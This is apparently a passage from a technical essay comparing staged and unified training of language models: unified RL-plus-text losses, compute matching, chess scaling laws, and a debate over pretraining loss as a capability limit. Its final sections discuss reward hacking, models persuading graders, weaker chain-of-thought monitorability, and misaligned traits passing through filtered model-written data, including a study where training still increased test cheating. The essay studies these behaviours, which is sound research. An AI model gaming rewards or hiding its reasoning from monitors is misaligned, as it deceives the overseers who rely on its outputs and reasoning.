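| Source | Text | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | documents | 1 |
| Mid-training | curated documents or worked solutions | 1 |
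| SFT | prompts with chosen answers | 0 on the prompt, 1 on the answer |
| RL with MaxRL | recent rollouts | $1/\hat p$ if correct, 0 if wrong |
| RL with REINFORCE | recent rollouts | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |

Suppose four of 16 rollouts on a prompt are correct. MaxRL gives each correct one a weight of 4, for a total of 16. If only one is correct, it gets a weight of 16, so the total is the same. Across prompts the model sometimes solves, an average rollout token therefore counts about as much as a corpus token. REINFORCE would give totals of 4 and 1 in these two cases.

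Ordinary staged training is the special case in which only one $\lambda_i$ is positive at a time, first for web text, then for curated text, then for rollouts. Unified training lets these periods overlap. But the loss doesn't determine the learning rate or the optimiser's settings, and Song and colleagues still changed both when RL began. Their experiments test whether mid-training text works better spread over pretraining and RL than in its own stage. They don't test RL from the first step, because all the RL runs started after pretraining had finished.

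### Generators, a buffer and a trainer

In the larger experiments, generators produce rollouts with a recent copy of the model, a buffer stores the scored rollouts, and a trainer combines them with static text in each batch. The trainer sends new parameters to the generators every four updates but doesn't wait for fresh rollouts, so some rollouts come from models more than four updates old. In snapshots from eight generators, the newest completed rollouts came from models 12 to 44 updates behind the trainer.

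With rollouts this old, the update no longer exactly matches the policy gradient. But wrong answers have zero weight, so reusing them can't cause the runaway negative updates described earlier.

The trainer took about 3.7 seconds per update, compared with 28.8 seconds for a conventional system that waited for new rollouts. The faster system used 24 GPUs and the slower one 16, so the 7.8-fold speedup is about 5.2-fold per GPU. Even that overstates the gain, because the faster trainer could reuse rollouts.

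### Puzzles for a small model

Song and colleagues first trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly web text. They then mid-trained it on logic puzzles in which people live on different floors of a tower and the clues refer to floor numbers, neighbours and best friends. A program wrote about 796,000 worked solutions, or 510 million tokens. The solutions showed how to find the person on the highest floor and how to look up someone's best friend, but combinations of the two, such as "the best friend of the person on the highest floor", appeared only in RL.

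There were three tests:

- Base had 8 or 9 people per puzzle, the same sizes as in part of the mid-training corpus.
- Extended had 10 or 11 people, sizes that first appeared during RL.
- A generalisation test had 12 people, a size that appeared nowhere in training.

After pretraining, the staged runs made one, two or four passes over the worked solutions and then used MaxRL on rollouts alone. The unified runs mixed the solutions into the last fifth of pretraining, where they made up 3% to 33% of the tokens, and then included a few in each RL batch. Every run used 512 rollouts per update, with 6,000 updates in Base and 12,000 in Extended.

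After RL, the best staged model scored 24.5% on single attempts in Base and 16.9% in Extended. Its coverage, measured as pass@16, was 73.5% in Base and 64.8% in Extended. The best unified models had higher accuracy on all three tests, though Song and colleagues show the final unified scores only in graphs. Part of the lead may be luck. They tried 25 unified mixtures but only six staged configurations, with two random seeds each, and compared the best of each type on the test questions.

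Staged and unified models differed most in how much they retained from pretraining. These are some results from before RL began. The general score averages five benchmarks, and the puzzle columns give accuracy on single attempts, in per cent:

| | Loss on web text (nats per token) | General score | Puzzles with familiar clues | Puzzles with new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2.537 | 42.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
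| Unified, 2.14 billion puzzle tokens | 2.540 | 42.00 | 51.98 | 1.31 |
| Staged, one pass, low learning rate | 4.135 | 38.49 | 65.15 | 2.09 |
| Staged, two passes, high learning rate | 12.356 | 35.05 | 86.97 | 1.86 |

The unified model learned the puzzles with almost no forgetting. The staged configuration that did best after RL (bottom row) had forgotten nearly everything except the puzzles. Its loss on web text was worse than 10.8 nats, the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability, and it scored at chance on four of the five general benchmarks. Mid-training on nothing but puzzles is much harsher than mid-training on a mixed corpus like Olmo 3's, so the table shows the danger of a narrow stage more than a weakness of stages in general.

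The scores before RL were also a poor guide to the scores after it. Of the six staged models, the one with the highest coverage on new combinations before RL (16.0%) had the lowest afterwards (54.5%), while the one with the lowest coverage before RL (8.3%) had the second highest afterwards (72.4%). Bansal and colleagues found, by contrast, that a checkpoint's pass@$k$ before RL predicts its pass@$k$ afterwards. Their checkpoints came from different points in one pretraining run, whereas these six models differed in number of passes and learning rate.

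### Where staged training did better

Holding the number of RL updates fixed doesn't equalise the computing. Song and colleagues estimated the cost of a run as

$$C=6N\,(T_{\text{pre}}+T_{\text{mid}}+T_{\text{mix}})+8N\,T_{\text{rollout}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and the $T$ terms count tokens of pretraining text, mid-training text before RL, mid-training text during RL, and rollouts. A rollout token costs a third more than a corpus token because the model has to generate it first.

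Staged training gave the highest accuracy in Base and Extended at intermediate budgets. Unified training was better at the smallest and largest budgets, and at almost every budget on the 12-person puzzles. The paper is inconsistent about coverage on the smaller puzzles. Staged training used compute more efficiently according to the main text, but unified training led at both small and large budgets according to an appendix that analyses the same runs.

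Adding more kinds of text didn't always help either. In eight configurations, Song and colleagues added a little of the original pretraining text to the RL batches, about one token for every ten mid-training tokens. The loss on held-out pretraining text fell in all eight, and general benchmark scores rose in seven, by less than 0.7 points each. But accuracy and coverage on the puzzles fell in most comparisons. There was little damage to repair, because RL without the extra text had raised the pretraining loss only from 2.54 to between 2.57 and 2.62.

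### Adding text to reinforcement learning on mathematics

The second set of experiments used a 0.76-billion-parameter model and more varied text. Song and colleagues pretrained it on 355 billion tokens and mid-trained it on 18 billion, then ran 12,000 updates of MaxRL on about 12,000 mathematics problems. In the unified runs, up to 5% of the tokens came from a further 240 million tokens of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning traces. The staged run trained on that corpus first and then did RL alone. The mathematics and coding columns each average two benchmarks, and the loss is measured on held-out mid-training text:

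| | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@32 | Coding, pass@1 | Change in text loss | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2 | 57.7 | 16.5 | 0 | 37.0 | 51.0 |
| Staged | 24.2 | 68.6 | 20.6 | +0.047 | 37.5 | 53.0 |
| No text during RL | 24.8 | 68.9 | 20.3 | +0.074 | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| 0.5% text | 24.3 | 68.3 | 16.5 | −0.087 | 40.0 | 62.0 |
| 1% text | 23.9 | 68.3 | 15.5 | −0.108 | 40.5 | 66.1 |
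| 2% text | 24.0 | 69.6 | 15.4 | −0.127 | 40.7 | 67.0 |
| 5% text | 23.9 | 69.7 | 15.9 | −0.147 | 40.8 | 65.1 |

Mixing in text hardly changed the mathematics scores. The text loss and MMLU ended up better than before RL, so the added text did more than prevent forgetting, and the model was still learning from the corpus. The large gains on SciQ, a set of science questions, may partly reflect formatting, since the scoring accepted only an answer label at the start of a very short reply. Formatting is less likely to explain the MMLU gain, because that score came from the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers.

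RL on mathematics alone raised coding accuracy by almost four points, but adding just 0.5% text removed the gain. Coding coverage didn't fall in the same way. With 5% text, pass@32 was 45.2%, slightly above the 44.6% without text. A possible explanation is that next-token prediction keeps probability spread over many continuations, which lowers accuracy on a single attempt but helps when there are many.

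Song and colleagues also removed the main code sources, which made up a quarter of the corpus. Coding accuracy with 0.5% text rose from 16.5% to 18.7%. Replacing those sources with Python answers that had passed tests brought no such improvement.

The timing of the text mattered too. Four schedules each averaged 0.5% text over the run. Runs with a constant share scored 16.5% on coding, and runs where the share rose steadily from zero scored 16.3%. Starting at 2% and falling to zero by the halfway point raised the coding score to 18.9%, with equally good mathematics scores but a smaller improvement in text loss. All these runs used the same loss function and sources, so data can explain their differences only if "data" includes when the model sees each text.

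### Learning another task afterwards

Training continued with 4,000 RL updates on 20,000 Python problems, without added text. The models whose mathematics training included text started with lower coding accuracy than the staged model but finished higher. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, the model trained with 5% text reached 32.7% on single attempts and 58.5% on pass@16, compared with 29.8% and 52.1% for the staged model. Its lead was smaller on HumanEval+, at 25.0% to 22.9% on single attempts, and that benchmark has only 164 problems.

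In a separate continuation on questions from physics, business, history and other subjects, the 2% and 5% models again started behind the staged model but finished with higher accuracy. The 5% model's pass@64 remained slightly below the staged model's.

Song and colleagues see these results as evidence that unified training gives later learning a better start. The comparison leaves out the most useful control, the model that used the same trainer with no added text. The staged run also differed in that it used fresh rollouts and subtracted a baseline.

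### Same mixture, different objective

The training data isn't all that matters, because two RL objectives, MaxRL and REINFORCE, produced different models from the same mixture. MaxRL had higher mathematics coverage, as reported earlier, but REINFORCE retained more in all six mixtures that Song and colleagues tried, with lower text loss and higher scores on two sets of science questions, SciQ and ARC-Challenge. At a constant 2% text, REINFORCE reduced text loss by 0.157 and scored 71.7 on SciQ, while MaxRL reduced it by 0.127 and scored 67.0.

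Some of this probably comes from the weights in the shared loss. REINFORCE gives the rollouts on a prompt less total weight than MaxRL does unless every rollout is correct, so the same number of corpus tokens makes up a larger part of the update. This roughly fits the results, since the text loss with REINFORCE at 1% text was close to that with MaxRL at 5%. But REINFORCE scored 73.9 on SciQ with 0.5% text, higher than MaxRL at any proportion, so the text's share of the update may not explain everything. Either way, a full description of the data in a unified run has to include the weights as well as the percentage of tokens from each source.

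### The InstructGPT text loss

The idea of combining RL with next-token prediction on static text isn't new. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI added a pretraining loss to the RL objective for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, to reduce the damage that RL did to its scores on public benchmarks. Methods of this kind usually average the two losses separately and choose a coefficient $\alpha$ for the text. With $N_R$ and $N_D$ for the summed losses on rollouts and static text, and $T_R$ and $T_D$ for their token counts, the two approaches are

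$$\mathcal L_{\text{separate}}=\frac{N_R}{T_R}+\alpha\frac{N_D}{T_D},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{unified}}=\frac{N_R+N_D}{T_R+T_D}=\frac{T_R}{T_R+T_D}\Big(\frac{N_R}{T_R}+\frac{T_D}{T_R}\cdot\frac{N_D}{T_D}\Big).$$

The unified loss is therefore the older loss with $\alpha=T_D/T_R$, apart from an overall scale. At 5% text, $\alpha$ is 5/95, or about 0.05. If rollouts become twice as long while the amount of text stays the same, $\alpha$ halves.

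Song and colleagues compared the unified loss with separate losses on the puzzles, mostly with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 0.5. With the same starting model and data, the unified loss didn't consistently win. It produced the highest final accuracy and coverage in Base and on the 12-person puzzles, but separate losses often did better in Extended. The best coefficient varied between configurations, so the unified loss's practical advantage is having one less setting to tune.

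In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) had already treated SFT and RL as compatible ways of using offline and online data, and adjusted the ratio of the two losses during training. Song and colleagues extend the idea to pretraining and justify adding the two losses by giving each RL update a likelihood target.

### Penalties and replay

Song and colleagues also tried KL penalties of three strengths in place of the added text. Stronger penalties limited the rise in text loss, but the strongest also reduced mathematics accuracy and coverage considerably. Every unified mixture scored higher on MMLU than any run with a penalty. But in coding, the weaker penalties gave higher accuracy than unified training, and the strongest gave the highest coverage.

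The form of the penalty helps explain the difference. For each token in a rollout it is $e^u-u-1$, where $u=\log\pi_0-\log\pi_\theta$ compares the base model's probability for the token with the current model's. If we ignore clipping and the age of the rollouts, the average gradient in a context $s$ is

$$-\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

This is the gradient of next-token prediction with the base model's own predictions as the targets. The penalty therefore acts like another source of text, but one that covers only contexts from mathematics rollouts and adds no information that isn't already in the base model. The unified runs included new text on many subjects, so their higher MMLU scores aren't surprising. A fairer test of retention alone would give both methods the same information.

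Replaying old data can also reduce forgetting without a unified loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data during fine-tuning greatly reduced forgetting, even at high learning rates, and that text generated by the model worked as well when the original data weren't available. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) added replay to GRPO on mathematics and coding in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that this better preserved coverage at up to 128 attempts. Much of the benefit that Song and colleagues measured may come from replay, which a developer can add to staged training.

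### Scale and adoption

Song and colleagues describe their experiments as small. Most runs optimised one RL task at a time, and computing costs kept them from mixing mid-training text into the larger model's pretraining. They found no mixture or schedule that was best for accuracy, coverage and retention together, and they have no scaling laws for predicting a good one. They also left open how the learning rate should change with the mixture. Stages don't disappear completely, since teaching a finished model a new task still requires a separate period of training.

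Reports on large models from November 2026 still describe training in stages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single training engine that accepts any loss function and is used for pretraining, mid-training, RL and on-policy distillation. Pretraining and mid-training share one data path. RL and distillation share another, though their objectives differ.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models. Three of them, including the largest, with 375 billion parameters, went through SFT after RL, which is a less usual order. That SFT stage first used both correct and incorrect solutions from other models, then repeated only the correct ones as the learning rate fell. The developers of both families must have made most of these choices before Song and colleagues published, so the reports don't show whether large laboratories will adopt unified training.

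## What must be matched when training methods are compared

In Song and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the best unified models beat the staged ones when every run had the same number of RL updates. When every run used the same amount of compute instead, staged training did better at some compute budgets. The results of comparing next-token prediction with RL often depend in this way on how the amount of training is measured.

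### Five ways to match two runs

| Held equal | Question the comparison answers | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which method gets more out of a fixed set of problems? | RL usually sees many answers per problem and SFT sees few |
| Correct rollouts | Does anything matter beyond the successes themselves? | failures, and the cost of finding successes |
| Total rollouts | Does the method matter once the amount of text is the same? | who wrote the text, and when |
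| Compute, including generation | Which method should a developer with a fixed budget choose? | the amount of text |
| Distance from the base model | Which method gains most for a given change in behaviour? | almost everything else |

An informative experiment has to leave some difference between the two methods, and its result is evidence about that one difference. If next-token prediction trains on every rollout from an RL run, in the same order and with the same weights, it makes the same updates as RL, provided clipping and penalties don't affect them. The two models would be identical, which would only confirm the algebra.

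An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model will later need a certain problem-solving method, and training on a problem helps only if at least one of the answers uses that method. An RL run samples 16 rollouts per problem. Four are correct, and each of those has a 10% chance of using the method, so the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. The alternative is SFT on answers from a model ten times as large. Those answers are always correct, but each has only a 5% chance of using the method, so the chance that at least one of $n$ answers does is $1-0.95^n$.

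For a model with $N$ parameters, learning from a token takes about $6N$ arithmetic operations and generating one takes about $2N$. If all answers are equally long, the RL run takes $16\times 8N=128N$ operations for each token of answer length. Training on an SFT answer takes $6N$ operations per token, plus $20N$ if the larger model still has to write the answer.

| Held equal | SFT answers per problem | SFT | RL |
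|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with one answer each for SFT | 1 | 5% | 34% |
| Correct answers | 4 | 19% | 34% |
| Total answers | 16 | 56% | 34% |
| Compute, if the SFT answers already exist | 21 | 66% | 34% |
| Compute, including writing the SFT answers | 4.9 | 22% | 34% |

RL does better in three rows and SFT in two. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that SFT did better relative to RL when it used all the solutions to each problem instead of one. The fourth row is the relevant comparison for a developer who already owns a large set of solutions, and the last row is for one who has to pay for them.

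Even "compute" can be measured in different ways. Song and colleagues count $8N$ operations per rollout token. Shen and colleagues count $10N$, because their KL penalty requires running a frozen copy of the model on each rollout. Both groups assume that generating a token takes a third as much computing as learning from it. In the Olmo 3 run, generation took about five times as much processor time as learning, because a model generates tokens one after another, which uses processors inefficiently. At that ratio, a rollout token takes about six times as much processor time as a corpus token. Two runs with equal operation counts can therefore need very different amounts of processor time.

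Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training on self-written text reduces forgetting because it moves the model less far from the base model. Comparing only models that have moved equally far would remove this benefit, so it can't show how large the benefit is, but it can show whether anything else affects forgetting. The small experiment in which two models moved the same distance but forgot different amounts suggests that something else does affect it.

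Equal amounts of data may also favour one method. According to the theory in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, SFT works best on a small number of hard examples, whereas RL keeps improving with more data if the tasks aren't too difficult. If so, no single dataset size is fair to both. A better comparison would vary the dataset size for each method, give both the same number of tuning runs, and plot each method's best result at each budget.

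### Why pass@1, pass@k and held-out loss disagree

The choice of measure can change the winner too. Suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard. Model A has a pass rate of 0.9 on the easy problems and 0.001 on the hard ones, while Model B has pass rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 45% | 35% |
| pass@16 | 51% | 99% |
| Average of $-\ln p$ | 3.51 | 1.15 |

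Pass@1 is the average pass rate, so A's reliability on easy problems outweighs its failure on the hard ones. Pass@16 mostly counts the problems a model can solve at all. The logarithm in the last row heavily penalises pass rates near zero, so that row ranks the models in the same order as pass@16.

Held-out loss is also an average of negative log-probabilities, but over every token of an existing text. How well the model predicts most of those tokens is weak evidence of whether it can solve the problem. In a 1,000-token solution, raising the probability of one decisive token from 0.01 to 0.99 lowers the average loss by only $\ln 99/1000$, or 0.0046 nats. Slightly worse prediction of the wording can cancel that gain. When Song and colleagues ran RL on mathematics without added text, accuracy doubled while the loss on held-out text got worse.

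Shen and colleagues fine-tuned chess models either on solutions alone or on reasoning followed by the solution, and found that the better method depended on the metric. Training on solutions alone gave higher pass@1, but in the larger models, training with reasoning gave higher pass@16, especially on harder puzzles. One likely reason for the lower pass@1 with reasoning is that the solution made up a small part of each example, so it had little weight in the loss. Another is that the model had to predict the opponent's replies, and could base its next moves on a reply that the puzzle didn't contain. Pass@1 rose when the experimenters replaced the predicted replies with the real ones.

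RL then raised pass@1 in the chess models at every size. In all but the smallest, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Chess has few legal moves per position, so Shen and colleagues could explain this result by estimating the model's probability for each move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which raises coverage, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, which lowers coverage.

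### How to split compute between pretraining and RL

The chess models also provide the most detailed measurements of how pretraining and RL trade off. Shen and colleagues write each move as four tokens (the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check) from a vocabulary of 81. Pretraining used up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. RL then used puzzles with only one correct line of play, and a rollout earned a reward of 1 only if every move matched that line.

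The reasoning consists only of chess moves. To make examples for SFT, the experimenters had a pretrained model with 200 million parameters propose several continuations from each position. They merged these into a tree, wrote it out branch by branch, and added the best continuation as the answer. RL used GRPO with eight rollouts per puzzle.

They took 36 checkpoints from models of 20 to 680 million parameters, gave each the same SFT, and ran between 1,000 and 5,000 steps of RL. The results fit a joint scaling law:

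$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-20\big).$$

$R$ is pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty, $L$ is the pretraining loss on held-out human games, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the number of operations spent on RL. The first term is the accuracy after $10^{20}$ operations of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term adds $g$ for every tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$. The slope $g$ grows with the logarithms of $T$ and $N$, and $T$ matters about twice as much as $N$.

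Loss predicted accuracy after a lot of RL better than it predicted accuracy right after SFT. Shen and colleagues predicted each run's accuracy from the other runs, using only the model's size and amount of pretraining, and were typically off by about 2 percentage points.

The law also implies a best way to divide a budget. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining adds $h$ to accuracy and a tenfold increase in RL adds $g$. If we ignore the effect of pretraining on $g$, the best split satisfies

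$$\frac{h}{C_{\text{pre}}}=\frac{g}{C_{\text{RL}}},\qquad\text{so RL's share is}\qquad\frac{g}{g+h}.$$

Shen and colleagues did the full calculation numerically and found that RL's best share of the budget rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was best. In the simplified version, a tenfold increase in pretraining helps four times as much as a tenfold increase in RL at the first budget and 2.6 times as much at the second. Accuracy changes little near the best split, so the exact share isn't critical, but the upward trend also held for all the nearly optimal splits.

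These shares apply to pass@1. For pass@16, more pretraining often helped more than more RL at the same compute, so a developer planning to sample and check many answers should use less of it for RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found that including mid-training gave better results than RL alone at the same compute.

Extrapolating the law to large language models would be risky. When Shen and colleagues fitted it without the 680-million-parameter runs and then predicted them, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the smaller sizes. The straight line in $\log C_{\text{RL}}$ must also end eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Most of the runs ended before they levelled off, so the data provide little evidence of where the ceiling is. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* studied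 Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the efficiency of learning from RL levels off as models grow, whereas $g$ keeps rising with $N$.

In the usual formula for pretraining loss, the part that depends on the amount of text, $T$, also shrinks faster in chess (as $T^{-0.68}$) than in language (about $T^{-0.28}$). Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text, using 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Lower loss again predicted higher accuracy after RL, and more text again predicted faster improvement. These results support the form of the law but not the 20% to 28% shares, because they come from a single model size. The first RL run of Olmo 3 used roughly 0.3% as many operations as its pretraining, and we can't tell from the chess results whether that was too little.

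### Prediction loss as a yardstick for frontier models

Whether pretraining loss can stand in for capability became a policy question in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI methods harness an ability that comes from training a model to predict a very large corpus. It therefore proposed perplexity, whose logarithm is the cross-entropy loss, as a measure that developers could share. Companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

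OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

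Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, however, it misses everything that RL adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from the reply, with capability measured by Anthropic's internal index:

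| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The figures support both men to some extent. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a lower loss, and o1 scored 15.5 points higher with the same loss. The chess law would predict this, since it has one term for pretraining loss and another for RL. A limit on loss would restrict the first term but not the second. The o1 and o3 gains aren't all due to training, though, because those models also do much more computing before they answer. OpenAI acknowledges that this benefit doesn't show up in the loss either.

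In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would miss. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on a public capability index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material, which partly answers the objection that OpenAI's figures depend on its choice of code.

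Release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months, including fine-tuning data and longer reasoning, so the 52% isn't an estimate of RL's contribution. The 52% also comes from a period without a limit. If there were a limit, companies would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover, so Ivanov treats halving the rate of progress as the most a limit could achieve.

Kaplan's other objections are about incentives. A company could change its reported loss through its training choices or the format of the evaluation. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be highly capable. Companies also measure loss on different private code, so outsiders can compare trends but not levels. A limit on pretraining loss would also encourage companies to scale up RL instead. According to The Rupture Brief's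 2026 article *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, Kaplan warns that this might be more dangerous.

The likelihood form of RL suggests a partial remedy for tasks with a checker, which is to compare models by their average $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of answering correctly. This is a model's loss on answering correctly, and it does reflect what RL adds. Measuring it takes a lot of compute for hard tasks, since estimating a pass rate of one in a million takes millions of attempts.

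### Whether less RL is safer at equal capability

The main argument for using less RL is that a reward for the final result doesn't specify how to reach it. If a language model grades the answers, and persuading the grader is easier than solving the problem, RL reinforces persuasion. People can also guess roughly how a model trained on web text will continue a web page, whereas nobody could have worked out AlphaZero's moves from its training code.

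This argument is about how much freedom the training leaves, which can't be determined from the method's name. Policy gradient with the $1/\pi$ reward leaves no more freedom than next-token prediction, and on-policy distillation scores each token. But SFT on rollouts from a loosely supervised RL run copies whatever that run found. The kind of reward also matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports that rewarding the steps of a solution as well as its result reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended.

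The case for using less RL is weaker when models are compared at equal capability. A model with less RL needs a stronger base model to be as useful, and the stronger base may be the greater danger, particularly if someone later adds the missing RL. RL also teaches some of what makes a model useful, such as finishing long tasks, and any substitute would have to teach that too.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that models with lower base loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which developers partly rely on to monitor them. Replacing RL with pretraining could therefore make a model's behaviour easier to predict in ordinary cases while making its reasoning harder to check. We can't tell from this correlation which effect is larger.

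Models with equal capability and similar RL can also differ in safety because of earlier data. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a language model learned chess through SFT and then RL. SFT on the single best move led to strong play, but after RL the written reasoning often didn't fit the chosen move. SFT on sequences of several moves led to comparable play with reasoning that did fit, a difference that comparing playing strength alone would have missed.

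### Pretraining on edited rollouts

Under one proposal, developers would try to keep what RL discovers without running RL on the final model. They first pretrain a model on text from before language models existed, plus human-written examples of conversation, reasoning and tool use, then train it with RL until it is capable. People or another model edit the successful rollouts, adding variety and rejecting any that are deceptive or reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. The developers add the edited rollouts to the pretraining corpus and either pretrain from scratch or continue from a saved checkpoint. They can repeat this cycle, and the final model is trained only by next-token prediction.

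The three versions of the claim about data have different implications here. The algebraic version has none, because it concerns the form of an update and not the resulting behaviour. If the empirical version is right, a model trained on an RL-trained model's unedited rollouts should pick up its faults along with its skills, so any gain in safety has to come from the editing. The conceptual version treats pretraining as a kind of RL, so on that view avoiding the methods usually called RL offers no protection. Someone who rejects the conceptual version, and thinks that certain drives form only when a model's own actions have consequences, would expect the model trained on rollouts to be safer than the RL-trained one even without editing.

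Experiments on model-written text mostly support the empirical version. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. Misaligned behaviour also transferred through filtered lists of numbers. The transfer generally failed when the two models were built from different base models.

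The proposal doesn't say whether to continue from a saved checkpoint or pretrain again from new random parameters, and that last result bears on the choice. Continuing from a checkpoint gives the new model the same starting parameters as the model that wrote the rollouts, and hidden traits pass on under that condition. Pretraining again should largely prevent this but would cost much more, and the model could still learn faults that are visible in the text.

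Editing may help with the hidden traits. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the transfer to a small number of tokens where models with different biases would have predicted different tokens, and found that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. But rejecting bad outcomes isn't enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner prompted a model to cheat on coding tests, discarded every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt, after which it cheated more. The honest answers still contained reasoning that focused on the tests, so an editor would have to judge the reasoning as well as the result.

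The trait did not come from RL in any of these experiments. The preference for owls came from a prompt, and the misalignment came from earlier fine-tuning. The experiments show that text can carry a trait, but someone who believes that RL creates a special kind of goal could reply that the model that wrote the text had not been given such a goal.

A direct test would compare the RL-trained model with two copies of its starting checkpoint, one trained on the RL-trained model's unedited rollouts and the other on edited versions of them. The experimenters would adjust the amount of training until all three models were equally capable, then measure cheating, deception and whether the written reasoning fits the answers. If the RL-trained model differed from the copy trained on unedited rollouts, that would suggest an effect of the training method. Differences between the two copies would suggest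 an effect of the editing. The copy trained on edited rollouts might need extra text to match the others' capability, since Hou and colleagues found that even wrong rollouts were useful for training.

The test would also need many samples. A model that does something harmful in 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of doing it at least once in 1,000 attempts, but an evaluation with 100 attempts would probably miss it.
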